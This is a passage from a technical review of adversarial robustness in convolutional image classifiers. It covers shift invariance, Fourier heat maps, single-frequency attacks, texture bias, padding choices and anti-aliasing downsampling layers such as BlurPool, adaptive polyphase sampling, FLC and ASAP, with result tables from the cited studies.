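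One theorem attributes fragility to shift invariance, a property particular to convolutional networks that means they give the same answer wherever an object appears in the image. In *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) proved that a linear classifier invariant to circular shifts can separate two classes only by the sum of their pixel values. If it weighted pixels unequally, its score would change as the image shifted.

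In one example, two images of $d$ pixels have a grey background of value 0. One has a single white dot (1) and the other a single black dot (−1). An unrestricted linear classifier can separate them with a margin of 2. If the classifier must give all shifted copies of an image the same answer, the margin drops to $2/\sqrt d$, which is 0.07 for a 28×28 image. An attacker can then change the answer by altering every pixel slightly, because the small changes add up to more than the value of the dot.

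Singla and colleagues extended the result to infinitely wide two-layer convolutional networks that average over all positions at the end. They then trained real networks on the two images. Changing the fully connected network's classification took a perturbation with an average length close to 1, about as long as the image itself, while the shift-invariant convolutional network needed only about $1/\sqrt d$. A fully connected network with random weights would typically change its classification at a distance of about $1/\sqrt d$ too, rather than the 1 measured after training, so the random-weight theorems settle little about trained networks.

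On MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, fully connected networks again withstood attack better than shift-invariant convolutional ones, and making a convolutional network less shift-invariant made it more robust. These results suggest that shift invariance makes networks less robust, and a redesigned weighted sum need not change that property. Filtering before downsampling strengthens shift invariance, so by this argument it could make a network easier to attack. But in synthetic tests, shift invariance reduced robustness only where including shifted copies of the training examples increased the dimensionality of the training set.

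## What tests on trained networks show about which perturbations do harm

The theorems about random weights do not show which perturbations harm a trained network most. Most tests of trained networks sort perturbations by spatial frequency, the number of light and dark cycles that fit across an image. Gradual changes in brightness, such as those across a sky, have low frequencies, and fine detail such as fur has high ones. Frequency suits the study of convolution because a convolution layer acts on each frequency separately, as the calculation of singular values showed.

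### The Fourier heat map

A Fourier heat map shows how often a network errs when a single wave pattern disturbs its input. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* uses the following recipe:

1. Choose a frequency, with $u$ cycles down the image and $v$ across.
2. Build the sine pattern $U_{u,v}$ with this frequency and scale it to a Euclidean length of 1.
3. Add the pattern to every test image $x$ with a fixed strength $a$ and a random sign $r$ (1 or −1), separately in each colour channel: $\tilde x = x + r\,a\,U_{u,v}$.
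4. Record the network's error rate on the altered images.
5. Repeat for every frequency and plot the error rates as a grid, with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

A 32×32 image has about 500 distinct stripe patterns, so a heat map based on 1,000 test images takes about half a million predictions. The strength used on CIFAR-10 was 4, which changes each value in a 1,024-pixel channel by about 0.125 (root mean square) on a scale from 0 to 1, or 32 steps out of 255. The stripes are easy to see and four times as strong as the usual adversarial limit of 8/255. A heat map therefore measures average errors under strong, regular noise, rather than errors under the worst perturbation.

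The study compared three networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10: one with ordinary training, one trained on images with added Gaussian noise, and one with adversarial training. The ordinary network made many errors under perturbations at all but the lowest frequencies. The other two were far more robust at high frequencies but slightly worse than the ordinary network at the very lowest. With random noise confined to those lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two.

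Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C, shows the same trade-off (in per cent, averaged over five severities):

| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise training | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96 | 94 | 87 | 92 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 83 | 74 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 80 | 80 | 88 |
| Pixelation | 73 | 90 | 85 | 92 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 69 |
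| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 82 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77 | 83 | 81 | 83 |

Fog and contrast mostly change low frequencies. Noise training lowered accuracy by 18 points on fog and 25 on contrast, compared with 3 on clean images. Adversarial training lowered it by 17 points on fog, 5 on contrast and 9 on clean images. The drop on contrast doesn't indicate a special weakness, since it is smaller than the drop on clean images.

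The last column is for a network with a fixed filter in front that removes high frequencies. It also gained on blur and pixelation and lost on fog and contrast, so the trade-off probably comes from the frequencies a network relies on.

However, an improved heat map does not guarantee better accuracy. The same study trained a network on random noise with the frequency content of fog. The network's heat map improved at low frequencies, but its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74% to 46%. Fog has a spatial structure that random noise of the same frequencies lacks and that a test with one wave at a time cannot capture. The study suggests that accuracy also fell because natural images have most of their content at low frequencies, which makes low frequencies much harder for a network to learn to ignore than high ones.

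### One wave for every image

Single waves can also serve as an attack. In *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) analysed a stack of circular convolution layers with a stride of 1 and no activations. They proved that such a stack always amplifies some single wave, with its own strength in each colour channel, at least as much as any other input. The proof doesn't cover networks with ReLU, so they tested those networks directly.

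The attack tries a wave of each frequency on a batch of images, picks the one that changes the most predictions, and adds it to every image. It needs only the network's predicted labels. On CIFAR-10, with changes of at most 10/255 per pixel, the chosen wave changed between 51% and 82% of predictions, depending on the architecture. Random noise within the same limit changed 5% to 8%.

On ImageNet, a single wave applied to all images and all four networks changed 35% to 50% of predictions at 10/255 and 62% to 76% at 20/255, while random noise changed at most 20%. Universal perturbations that an earlier team had optimised for particular networks changed somewhat more predictions at 10/255, between 46% and 65%. But three of the four networks trained on MNIST barely reacted to any wave.

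A fully connected network had no comparable weak spots on most of the datasets, and Tsuzuku and Sato take this as evidence that convolution contributes to the weakness. But fully connected networks are also much less accurate on colour photographs, so the two kinds of network differ in more than their sensitivity to waves.

The ImageNet networks were most sensitive to low and middle frequencies and fairly robust to high ones. This is compatible with *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, which found an ordinary ImageNet network sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, because that paper's ImageNet heat map only goes up to 31 cycles across the image. A 224-pixel image can hold up to 112 cycles, so the highest frequencies on the map are in the low to middle part of the full range.

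### Detail that people cannot see

Networks can also gain accuracy from fine detail that people barely notice. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split CIFAR-10 images into a low-frequency part, with up to 12 cycles across the image, and a high-frequency part containing the rest. They show eight test images for which a ResNet-18 correctly labeled the high-frequency part, which people can barely recognize, but misclassified the low-frequency part, which looks nearly identical to the original. Because Wang and colleagues selected them, the eight images don't show how common such cases are.

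A second experiment better shows how much the high frequencies contribute. Wang and colleagues trained networks on only the low or only the high frequencies of each image, then tested them on ordinary images. Networks trained on low frequencies reached 62% to 77% accuracy, depending on where the split was. Those trained on high frequencies reached 20% with the split at 4 cycles, but only 9% to 13% with the split at 8 cycles or more, which is about as accurate as guessing among ten classes.

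*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* reports a more impressive result on ImageNet, where networks reached over 50% accuracy from high-frequency detail that is nearly invisible. But those networks were both trained and tested on filtered images. High frequencies evidently carry information about the class, but what a network learns from them alone helps little on ordinary images, where low frequencies dominate.

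Wang and colleagues also noticed that adversarially trained networks have smoother kernels in their first layer, with smaller differences between neighbouring weights. Smoother kernels pass less high-frequency detail, so they tried smoothing the kernels of already trained networks by adding to each weight a share of its eight neighbours. The strongest smoothing raised an ordinary network's accuracy under a PGD attack of radius 0.03 (about 8/255) from 0.3% to 8.6%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 86% to 63%. Smoothing an adversarially trained network lowered its accuracy under the same attack from 40% to 34%, though it raised accuracy when the attack radius was tripled. Smooth kernels therefore seem to be more a by-product of adversarial training than the source of its robustness.

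### Small filters and shared weights

Small filters may be one reason networks use high frequencies. Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, base this hypothesis on the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, under which a filter confined to a small area cannot also be confined to a narrow band of frequencies. A kernel as wide as the image can respond to one frequency alone, but a 3×3 kernel must respond almost as strongly to nearby frequencies. Tsuzuku and Sato confirmed this limit on 3×3 kernels by training single layers to respond to one chosen wave.

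The principle explains why small filters cannot separate frequencies cleanly, but not why training should favour high frequencies. A 3×3 averaging filter, for example, is also small, yet it reduces the checkerboard pattern to a ninth of its strength. The case for a bias towards high frequencies therefore depends mostly on experiments.

Ortega Caro and colleagues compared four kinds of small network on CIFAR-10: ordinary convolution with small filters, convolution with filters as wide as the image, fully connected layers, and locally connected layers. A locally connected layer also has small filters, but it learns separate weights for each position. In the most direct test, the researchers hid a cue to the correct class in one frequency band of every training and test image. Networks that readily learn from that band should become much more accurate. Without a cue, linear networks of these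 kinds reach about 35% to 41%. With it, those with three hidden layers scored as follows (accuracy in per cent):

| Type of layer | Low-frequency cue | Middle-frequency cue | High-frequency cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small filters, shared weights | 100 | 94 | 98 |
| Full-width filters, shared weights | 100 | 40 | 41 |
| Small filters, separate weights | 100 | 47 | 55 |
| Fully connected | 100 | 46 | 41 |

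Only the ordinary convolution made good use of the middle- and high-frequency cues, so the bias seems to depend on both small filters and shared weights. Its advantage was much smaller with one hidden layer (54% on the high-frequency cue), which suggests that depth strengthens the bias.

The adversarial perturbations of these networks followed a similar pattern, with the most high-frequency content for small shared filters. The difference disappeared on MNIST, which has little useful fine detail, so the effect also requires data with useful high-frequency detail. Across the networks, the frequency content of the learned features correlated fairly weakly with that of the perturbations, with a rank correlation of 0.24 to 0.50.

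The adversarial perturbations for vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches and have almost no convolution, were lower in frequency than those for a ResNet-18 of similar accuracy. The attack succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for every network in the study. These success rates are too close to 100% to rank the designs by robustness, but they show that an attack can work well without the high-frequency bias.

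### Texture and shape

Another explanation of fragility is that networks recognise objects by local texture, which noise or blur easily disturbs. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) showed 1,280 images to people in a laboratory and to four convolutional networks. Each image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time, AlexNet 43%, GoogLeNet 31%, ResNet-50 22% and VGG-16 17%.

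To test whether the architecture caused the texture bias, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time. Its convolution layers had the same design as before, so the texture bias must come largely from the training images. Training on ordinary ImageNet seems to favor this bias, since a network that can only combine evidence from 9×9-pixel patches still had the correct class among its top five predictions for 70% of images.

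The retrained network was more robust to nearly every distortion in the study, though its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet fell from 76% to 60%. The exception was blur, which harmed the shape-biased network more than the ordinary one. Geirhos and colleagues suggest this is because the painted images contain unusually strong high frequencies. A preference for shape is therefore not the same as a preference for low frequencies, and a layer that filters out fine detail won't necessarily make a network recognise shapes.

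### Padding, and kernels computed from the input

Even the values outside the image border can affect robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *On the Interplay of Convolutional Padding and Adversarial Robustness*, compared the usual border of zeros with three alternatives: mirroring the image at its edge (reflect), repeating the edge pixels (replicate), and continuing from the opposite edge (circular). They trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 ten times for each setting. Because larger attacks defeated all the ordinary networks, they compared those under very small perturbations, such as 1/255 in ℓ∞, and the adversarially trained ones under larger perturbations, such as 8/255. The average accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent, was:

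| Training | Kernel | Zeros | Reflect | Replicate | Circular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3×3 | 8.5 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Ordinary | 9×9 | 39.2 | 34.8 | 36.4 | 30.5 |
| Adversarial | 3×3 | 36.9 | 36.8 | 35.9 | 32.1 |
| Adversarial | 9×9 | 37.5 | 37.3 | 36.9 | 31.1 |

Zero padding did best in networks trained normally. After adversarial training, its lead over reflect and replicate padding almost disappeared, and with 3×3 kernels reflect padding was 1.3 points more accurate than zero padding on clean images. Circular padding, which the Fourier theorems assume, came last in every comparison. Removing the padding also reduced robustness.

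Kernel size made a much larger difference after ordinary training. Going from 3×3 to 9×9 kernels with zero padding added 31 points, compared with less than one point after adversarial training. The padding widens with the kernel, so the experiment doesn't fully separate their effects, though Gavrikov and Keuper suspect the kernel matters more. A redesigned layer that helps an ordinary network against tiny perturbations may similarly add almost nothing to adversarial training.

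Dynamic convolution is a bigger departure from the standard layer, because it computes the kernel from the input, often separately for each position. Noise then enters the calculation twice. If a fixed weight $w$ multiplies an input value $x$, noise $\delta$ changes the product by $w\delta$. If the noise also shifts the weight by $\Delta w$, the change is

$$(w+\Delta w)(x+\delta)-wx \;=\; w\delta + x\,\Delta w + \delta\,\Delta w$$

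*Bi-volution* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found signs of this weakness in DDF-ResNet-50, a dynamic network with 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet. ResNeXt-50, which has fixed kernels, is less accurate on clean images (77.8%) but was more accurate under Gaussian and shot noise. The two were about equal under impulse noise, and DDF-ResNet-50 was more accurate under speckle noise. Hu and colleagues then combined dynamic and fixed convolution in parallel branches and improved how the network generates its kernels. Together, these changes raised accuracy by an average of 3.0 points over the four kinds of noise, and from 47.5% to 48.7% over all corruptions.

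The dynamic network still did better than a plain ResNet-50 on all four kinds of noise, so it is fragile only compared with a strong fixed-kernel design. The experiments cover only common corruptions, and the extra terms in the formula could matter more when an attacker chooses $\delta$.

### Whether adversarial examples are mainly high-frequency

Many researchers treat adversarial perturbations as a high-frequency phenomenon because they often look like fine grain, and for ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 this is partly right. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* found that successful PGD perturbations of such a network were spread roughly evenly over all frequencies. Natural images have most of their content at low frequencies, so the perturbations contain proportionally more fine detail than the images do.

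Successful perturbations of the adversarially trained network, by contrast, were mostly low-frequency, much like natural images. Low-frequency attacks can work, then, at least against networks that resist high-frequency ones. The study did not try an attack restricted to low frequencies on the ordinary network, but it argues from the heat map that one would easily succeed. Tsuzuku and Sato tested this more directly and found that their ImageNet networks were vulnerable to waves of low and middle frequency.

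This explains why JPEG compression and other ways of removing fine detail have failed as defences. They block some perturbations, but an attacker who knows about the filter can use the frequencies it lets through. Any convolution layer whose only protection is to suppress high frequencies has the same weakness.

The most harmful frequencies also vary between networks. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, 2023) measured networks' sensitivity to different frequencies using the Fourier transform of the gradient with respect to the input. They found that this sensitivity depends on the dataset, training method and architecture.

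*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) supports this with an analysis of PGD perturbations of a vision transformer with ordinary training on ImageNet. The transformer relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart, and more on middle frequencies than the two models compared with it, one of which was an adversarially trained transformer. Reliance on middle frequencies is therefore not unique to networks built from small filters.

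*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) extends the approach to models that process both images and text. It adds noise of equal strength to one frequency band at a time, and accuracy falls most when the noise is in the bands where the model is best at detecting faint patterns. This supports the idea behind the heat map, that a network is most easily disturbed at the frequencies it uses most.

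*Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) still uses heat maps, applying them to networks with most of their weights removed, but it does so only on CIFAR-10 and leaves a systematic test on larger images to future work. None of these recent studies replaces one type of convolution layer with another, so the evidence that small shared filters cause a high-frequency bias still comes mainly from the small CIFAR-10 networks of 2020.

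## Experiments that filter features before reducing their resolution

When a layer halves the resolution of a feature map by keeping every second value in each direction, it can turn a fine-grained perturbation into a much coarser one. Signal engineers call this aliasing and prevent it by blurring a signal before sampling it more sparsely. Most convolutional networks omit the blur. Between 2018 and 2023, several research groups added it and measured how much the networks improved.

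### How a stride turns grain into a flat signal

Take a row of pixels that alternates between +1 and −1:

$$+1,\;-1,\;+1,\;-1,\;+1,\;-1,\;\dots$$

Suppose a row of values alternates between +1 and −1. Sampling with a stride of 2 keeps the first, third and fifth values, and the result is a constant +1. If the row shifts by one pixel, the same positions hold −1 and the result is a constant −1. Sampling has turned the finest pattern the row can hold into a flat one, and its sign depends on a shift too small to notice.

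The blur [1, 2, 1]/4 replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. At a +1 this gives (−1 + 2 − 1)/4 = 0, and at a −1 it gives (1 − 2 + 1)/4 = 0. Sampling after the blur therefore produces 0 in both cases.

An attacker could use the same effect. After the stride, grain of strength $\varepsilon$ on a plain surface becomes a uniform change in brightness of $\varepsilon$. In two dimensions, a stride of 2 discards three of every four pixels, so the attacker can target the pixels that survive and use the others to hide the change. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, built such an attack against a toy system that computes horizontal differences in brightness. Changes of 16/255 left the image looking the same to a person but completely changed the system's output.

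The sampling theorem states when a stride is safe. A pattern survives sampling only if every cycle gets more than two samples. For a row of $N$ pixels and a stride of $s$, the highest frequency $f_{\max}$ in the row, in cycles, must satisfy

$$f_{\max} < \frac{N}{2s}$$

Sampling a row of $N$ pixels with a stride of 2 turns a frequency $f$ between $N/4$ and $N/2$ into $N/2-f$. A row of 224 pixels, for example, keeps only patterns of up to 56 cycles intact, and a pattern of 100 cycles becomes one of 12. In two dimensions, each frequency component of the smaller map is the average of four components of the original, and later layers receive only that average.

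A strided convolution can cause aliasing because it is equivalent to a convolution with a stride of 1, which cannot cause aliasing, followed by a step that discards some of the values. Max pooling can cause aliasing for the same reason. ReLU keeps every position, but it cuts off the negative half of a wave. This leaves sharp corners containing new high frequencies, which the next stride can alias.

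### One-pixel shifts

If every layer had a stride of 1 and the network ended by averaging each feature map over all positions, shifting the image would only shift the feature maps, and the network's output would stay the same apart from effects at the border. Strides larger than 1 limit this guarantee to shifts that are multiples of the product of all the strides in each direction. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) gives this product as 60 for InceptionResNetV2, so exact invariance holds for only one in 3,600 shifts.

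They also proved that strides do no harm when the feature maps meet the sampling condition. In that case the samples at positions $x_i$ determine the full map $r(x)$ through a fixed interpolation function $B$, and

$$\sum_x r(x)=\sum_i r(x_i)\sum_x B(x-x_i)=K\sum_i r(x_i)$$

where $K$ is a constant. The sum over the coarse grid is proportional to the sum over the full grid, which a shift does not change.

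Real networks don't meet the condition. Azulay and Weiss shifted 1,000 ImageNet photographs by one pixel each and counted how often the top answer changed. With images cropped as in training, it changed 5% to 14% of the time for VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. When they shrank each photograph to about 100 pixels and placed it on a black background, the figure rose to between 11% and 29%. They didn't search for harmful shifts, so these figures measure average fragility, not the worst case.

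Azulay and Weiss found that training on randomly shifted crops had taught all the networks to ignore shifts only in images similar to those in the training set. Photographers tend to centre their subject and fill the frame with it; nearly all ImageNet pictures of Tibetan terriers, for example, are close-ups of the face. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer on the test images most similar to the training images, but did so nearly 30% of the time on the least similar. A small network trained on CIFAR-10 without any strides was perfectly invariant to shifts, even for images of sizes it had never seen, and about as accurate (80%) as a version with strides. Running large images through such a network would take far too much computation.

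### Whether trained networks learn to prevent aliasing

A convolution layer could learn to blur, so a network might prevent aliasing without a special layer. In *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, Ribeiro and Schön (2021) checked whether this happens in a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet. They compared the frequency content of the feature maps just before and after each of the seven points where the network reduces resolution. They counted a frequency as aliased if a higher frequency contributed substantially to it.

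About half of all frequency components were aliased, and the share was highest in the last layers. Most aliased components combined several original frequencies, which makes the originals hard to recover. The share of aliased components was almost the same for images the network classified correctly and images it got wrong.

However, aliasing does not necessarily destroy information. Ribeiro and Schön also trained a 20-layer network to tell apart 400 wave patterns of different frequencies, and it reached 99.2% accuracy even though more than half of its internal components were aliased. Performance improved with width but not with depth. Ribeiro and Schön suspect that different channels hold different mixtures of the merged frequencies, which allows later layers to recover the original.

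They then attacked the ResNet-34 with 100 steps of PGD. The attack destroyed its accuracy but raised the share of aliased components only slightly, so they concluded that aliasing is probably not the main weakness the attack exploits. Aliasing could still play a smaller role, because an attack could change what the aliased components contain without creating more of them.

Some evidence does link reduced aliasing to robustness. In *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023) cite their earlier finding that adversarially trained networks have less aliasing in their downsampling layers than ordinary ones. This is a correlation, and adversarial training may well produce both the robustness and the reduced aliasing. It also makes kernels smoother, but smoothing an ordinary network's kernels by hand did little to make it robust.

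### Blurring before the stride

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) introduced BlurPool, a layer that applies the engineers' remedy of blurring before reducing resolution to modern networks. Earlier networks had used average pooling, which blurs a little, but max pooling replaced it because it gave better accuracy. Zhang combined max pooling with blurring. Max pooling with a stride of 2 takes the maximum at every position and then discards some of the resulting values, and Zhang's method adds a blur between these two steps.

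In the repeating row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, taking the maximum of each window of two neighboring values gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Keeping every second maximum gives 0, 1, 0, 1, or 1, 1, 1, 1 if the row has shifted by one. Blurring the maxima with [1, 2, 1]/4 first changes the two results to 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are much closer.

For a strided convolution, BlurPool works as follows:

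1. Compute the convolution with a stride of 1.
2. Apply ReLU.
3. Blur each channel with a fixed filter, such as [1, 2, 1] or [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] in each direction, scaled so that its weights add up to 1.
4. Keep every second value in each direction.

The blur has no weights to learn, but the convolution has to cover four times as many positions. To save computation, Zhang left the first strided convolution of ResNet-50 unchanged.

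Zhang measured shift consistency, the share of cases in which a network gives the same answer for two different shifts of an image. The strongest of three filters raised ResNet-50's consistency on ImageNet by 2.1 percentage points, while doubling the number of layers raised it by 0.6. The filters also raised clean accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, even though blurring removes information.

The network's mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 76.4 to 73.4. Better accuracy on clean images explains only part of this drop, because the unnormalized error rate on corrupted images fell by 2.5 points, nearly three times as much as the error rate on clean images. Error fell most on noisy and pixelated images, as expected from a filter that reduces high frequencies. Zhang did not test the networks against adversarial attacks and named this as future work.

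BlurPool helped less when the network was trained on shifted images. On CIFAR-10, a VGG network trained without shifted images had a consistency of 88.1%, and the widest blur raised it to 98.1%. Training on shifted images raised the unmodified network's consistency to 96.6%. Adding the same blur then raised it by only 2.2 points and lowered accuracy on shifted images by 0.6 points.

When Azulay and Weiss repeated their test on ImageNet networks with BlurPool, a one-pixel shift of a small image on a black background still changed the answer about 15% of the time. They attribute this to the nonlinear steps that follow the blur. Suppose a feature map contains a single 1 among zeros, and the network applies the blur [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] (left unscaled for simplicity). Sampling then gives [0, 4, 4, 0] or [1, 6, 1, 0], depending on the position of the 1. Both add up to 8, so a purely linear network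 that averages at the end would give the same output for both. But a unit that responds only to values above 5 activates only in the second case, and no fixed blur can prevent this for every set of learned weights.

### Where to blur, and how much

A uniform blur also removes detail that the network could have used. *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) replaces it with blur filters that the network learns to predict. Before each reduction in resolution, a small convolution predicts a separate 3×3 or 5×5 filter for every position and each of eight groups of channels. A softmax makes each filter's weights positive and makes them add up to 1, so the filter can only average. Visualisations show stronger blurring around tree branches and the outlines of birds, and weaker blurring over smooth backgrounds.

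On ImageNet, ResNet-101 had a shift consistency of 90.6%. A fixed 5×5 blur raised it to 91.8%, and a blur predicted from the input raised it to 92.2%. Predicting the filters had a clearer benefit for accuracy, where the best predicted filters gained 1.3 points over the unmodified network and the best fixed filters gained 0.7. Part of that benefit may come from the extra trainable layers, which make the network larger. Because the layer computes its filter weights from the input, noise can disturb the filter as well as the features, as in dynamic convolution.

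Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*, kept fixed filters and asked where a network needs them. Their rule is to check whether any layer between the last nonlinear step and the stride has a kernel wider than one pixel, because such a layer can learn to blur. ResNet-50 most obviously lacks one in the shortcut connections that carry features past a block of layers and reduce their resolution. These shortcuts use a 1×1 kernel with a stride of 2, which ignores three quarters of the positions without blending them into the rest.

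The experiments support the rule fairly well. ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 76.5%, averaged over three training runs. Filters in the strided shortcuts alone raised it to 77.2%, and adding filters at the other strided layers except the first raised it to 77.5%. Filtering the first layer, whose 7×7 kernels are wide enough to blur, made the network slightly worse, and filtering every layer reduced accuracy to as low as 61.5%. In EfficientNet-B0, where the layers that reduce resolution already have 3×3 kernels or wider, filters raised accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point.

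The filters probably account for only a point or two of the improvement in mCE. The filtered ResNet-50 scored 70.0, compared with 73.4 for BlurPool and 76.7 for the ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested. But Vasconcelos and colleagues also trained an unfiltered ResNet-50 in their own setup, for twice as long, and it scored 71.2, so most of the 6.7-point difference probably comes from the training. With RandAugment, a standard recipe that distorts the training images at random, the unfiltered network scored 67.4 and filtered ones between 65.2 and 66.2. The gains from filters and augmentation therefore add up, but augmentation contributes more.

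Filtering and augmentation also help in different ways. Vasconcelos and colleagues removed one of 16 frequency bands at a time from the test images. This is roughly the reverse of a Fourier heat map, which adds a single frequency. The filtered network did better than the unfiltered one whichever band was missing. The network trained with augmentation did better when the lowest frequencies were missing and worse otherwise.

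### Choosing which pixels to keep

Shift consistency can be perfect without any blur. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, replaced the fixed sampling grid with one that depends on the content. A stride of 2 can start at an even or an odd position, and in one dimension this gives two possible results, called polyphase components:

$$y_0(n)=x(2n)\qquad\qquad y_1(n)=x(2n+1)$$

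In two dimensions, the adaptive polyphase sampling layer computes all four polyphase components and keeps the one with the largest norm. In the max-pooling example, the two components are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 1. The second has the larger norm, so the layer selects it whether or not the row has shifted.

When the input shifts by one pixel, the components only trade places and shift, so the layer selects the same values. If the network then averages over all positions, its output cannot change, and shift consistency is 100%. This guarantee holds only if pixels that leave one edge of the image re-enter at the opposite edge. When a camera moves, new content enters instead, and no sampling rule can guarantee the same output.

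*Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021) notes that in tasks that need an output at every pixel, the network must restore the right position when it enlarges the map, because how far the selected component shifts depends on which one the layer picked. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) learns the selection rule from data instead of always taking the component with the largest norm. It argues that invariance alone proves little, since a network that always outputs zero is also perfectly invariant.

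Polyphase selection makes a network's errors consistent across shifts, but it does not stop high frequencies from turning into low ones. The alternating row of +1 and −1 still becomes a constant, and because its two components have equal norms, a tiny perturbation can determine whether that constant is +1 or −1. An attacker might be able to exploit such near ties.

### Cutting out high frequencies exactly

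Short blur filters only weaken the frequencies that cause aliasing. The layer in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022), FLC for short, removes them completely:

1. Compute the Fourier transform of the feature map.
2. Rearrange it so that the lowest frequencies are in the centre.
3. Keep only the central half in each direction, which holds the frequencies that the smaller map can represent.
4. Transform the result back, which produces a map of half the height and width.

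Grabinski and colleagues found a flaw in this method. A sharp cut in frequency corresponds to an endless ripple in space, so edges in the feature map acquire faint echoes, known as ringing or spectral leakage. Their own layer, ASAP (aliasing and spectral artifact-free pooling), fades the frequencies out before cutting. Along each direction it multiplies the rearranged spectrum by a Hamming window,

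$$H(n)=\tfrac{25}{46}-\tfrac{21}{46}\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi n}{N}\Big)$$

which is 1 in the centre and falls to 0.09 at the ends. ASAP also swaps rows and columns before every other transform, because small rounding errors otherwise push the image gradually to one side.

On ImageNet, Grabinski and colleagues compared networks with ordinary training. They give plain accuracy on ImageNet-C instead of mCE, and the attacks in this table have an ℓ∞ radius of only 1/255 (all figures are accuracy in per cent):

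| Network | Downsampling | Clean | Corrupted | FGSM | Adaptive-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 75.9 | 40.8 | 36.0 | 0.07 |
| ResNet-50 | FLC | 77.1 | 50.5 | 59.1 | 0.53 |
| ResNet-50 | ASAP | 77.1 | 50.8 | 57.7 | 0.67 |
| MobileNet-v2 | Standard | 71.4 | 34.1 | 14.3 | 0.00 |
| MobileNet-v2 | FLC | 66.8 | 34.7 | 25.2 | 0.26 |
| MobileNet-v2 | ASAP | 66.8 | 35.1 | 25.6 | 0.29 |

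The ten-point gain on corrupted images for ResNet-50, the largest for any redesign of this kind, rests on a weak comparison. Grabinski and colleagues trained the redesigned networks themselves, once each, but took the standard ones ready-made from the PyTorch library. On CIFAR-10, they trained every network five times with identical settings, and ASAP raised accuracy on corrupted images by 0.2 to 3.2 points. This range is a better estimate of what ASAP contributes, at least for small images.

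ASAP raised ResNet-50's accuracy under the one-step FGSM attack by more than 20 points, but that gain is misleading because a multi-step attack of the same tiny size still fooled the network on over 99% of images. Removing aliasing from the downsampling layers evidently doesn't make an ordinary ImageNet network robust in the worst case.

FLC and ASAP have a more practical use in cheap adversarial training. Training on FGSM examples takes far less computation than training on PGD examples, but it sometimes fails in a way known as catastrophic overfitting: the network learns to resist the one-step attack while its accuracy under multi-step attacks drops to zero. Grabinski and colleagues trained three networks of each type with FGSM on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with PGD at 8/255. The table shows mean accuracy in per cent and the standard deviation across runs:

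| Network | Standard | FLC | ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 21.1 ± 14.9 | 32.2 ± 0.7 | 32.7 ± 0.6 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 23.4 ± 16.4 | 29.7 ± 11.8 | 37.6 ± 0.2 |
| PreAct-ResNet-18 | 32.5 ± 0.4 | 33.2 ± 0.2 | 33.2 ± 0.1 |

The large deviations suggest that some training runs collapsed and others did not. For PreAct-ResNet-18, whose standard version trained reliably, the new layers added only 0.7 points, so they seem to help mostly by making training fail less often. FLC's spread on WideResNet-50-2 suggests that it does not always prevent the collapse, although *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* presents it as a way to do so. None of these networks reached the 46% that Mądry and colleagues achieved with PGD training in 2017. However, the Fourier transforms only about double the training time, while stronger adversarial training multiplies it by eight or more.

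### The case that aliasing drives adversarial attacks

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba went furthest in treating aliasing as a cause of adversarial examples, changing every operation that can produce it, not only the strides. Their network doubles the resolution of the feature map before each ReLU so that the map can represent the high frequencies the ReLU adds, then blurs the map and reduces its resolution again. It also blurs the map before and after max pooling.

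They also altered ReLU itself. Ordinary ReLU may set nearly all values in a channel to zero, and what remains can then be mostly aliased noise. Their version, QReLU, first raises all values in a channel $z$ if too many are negative:

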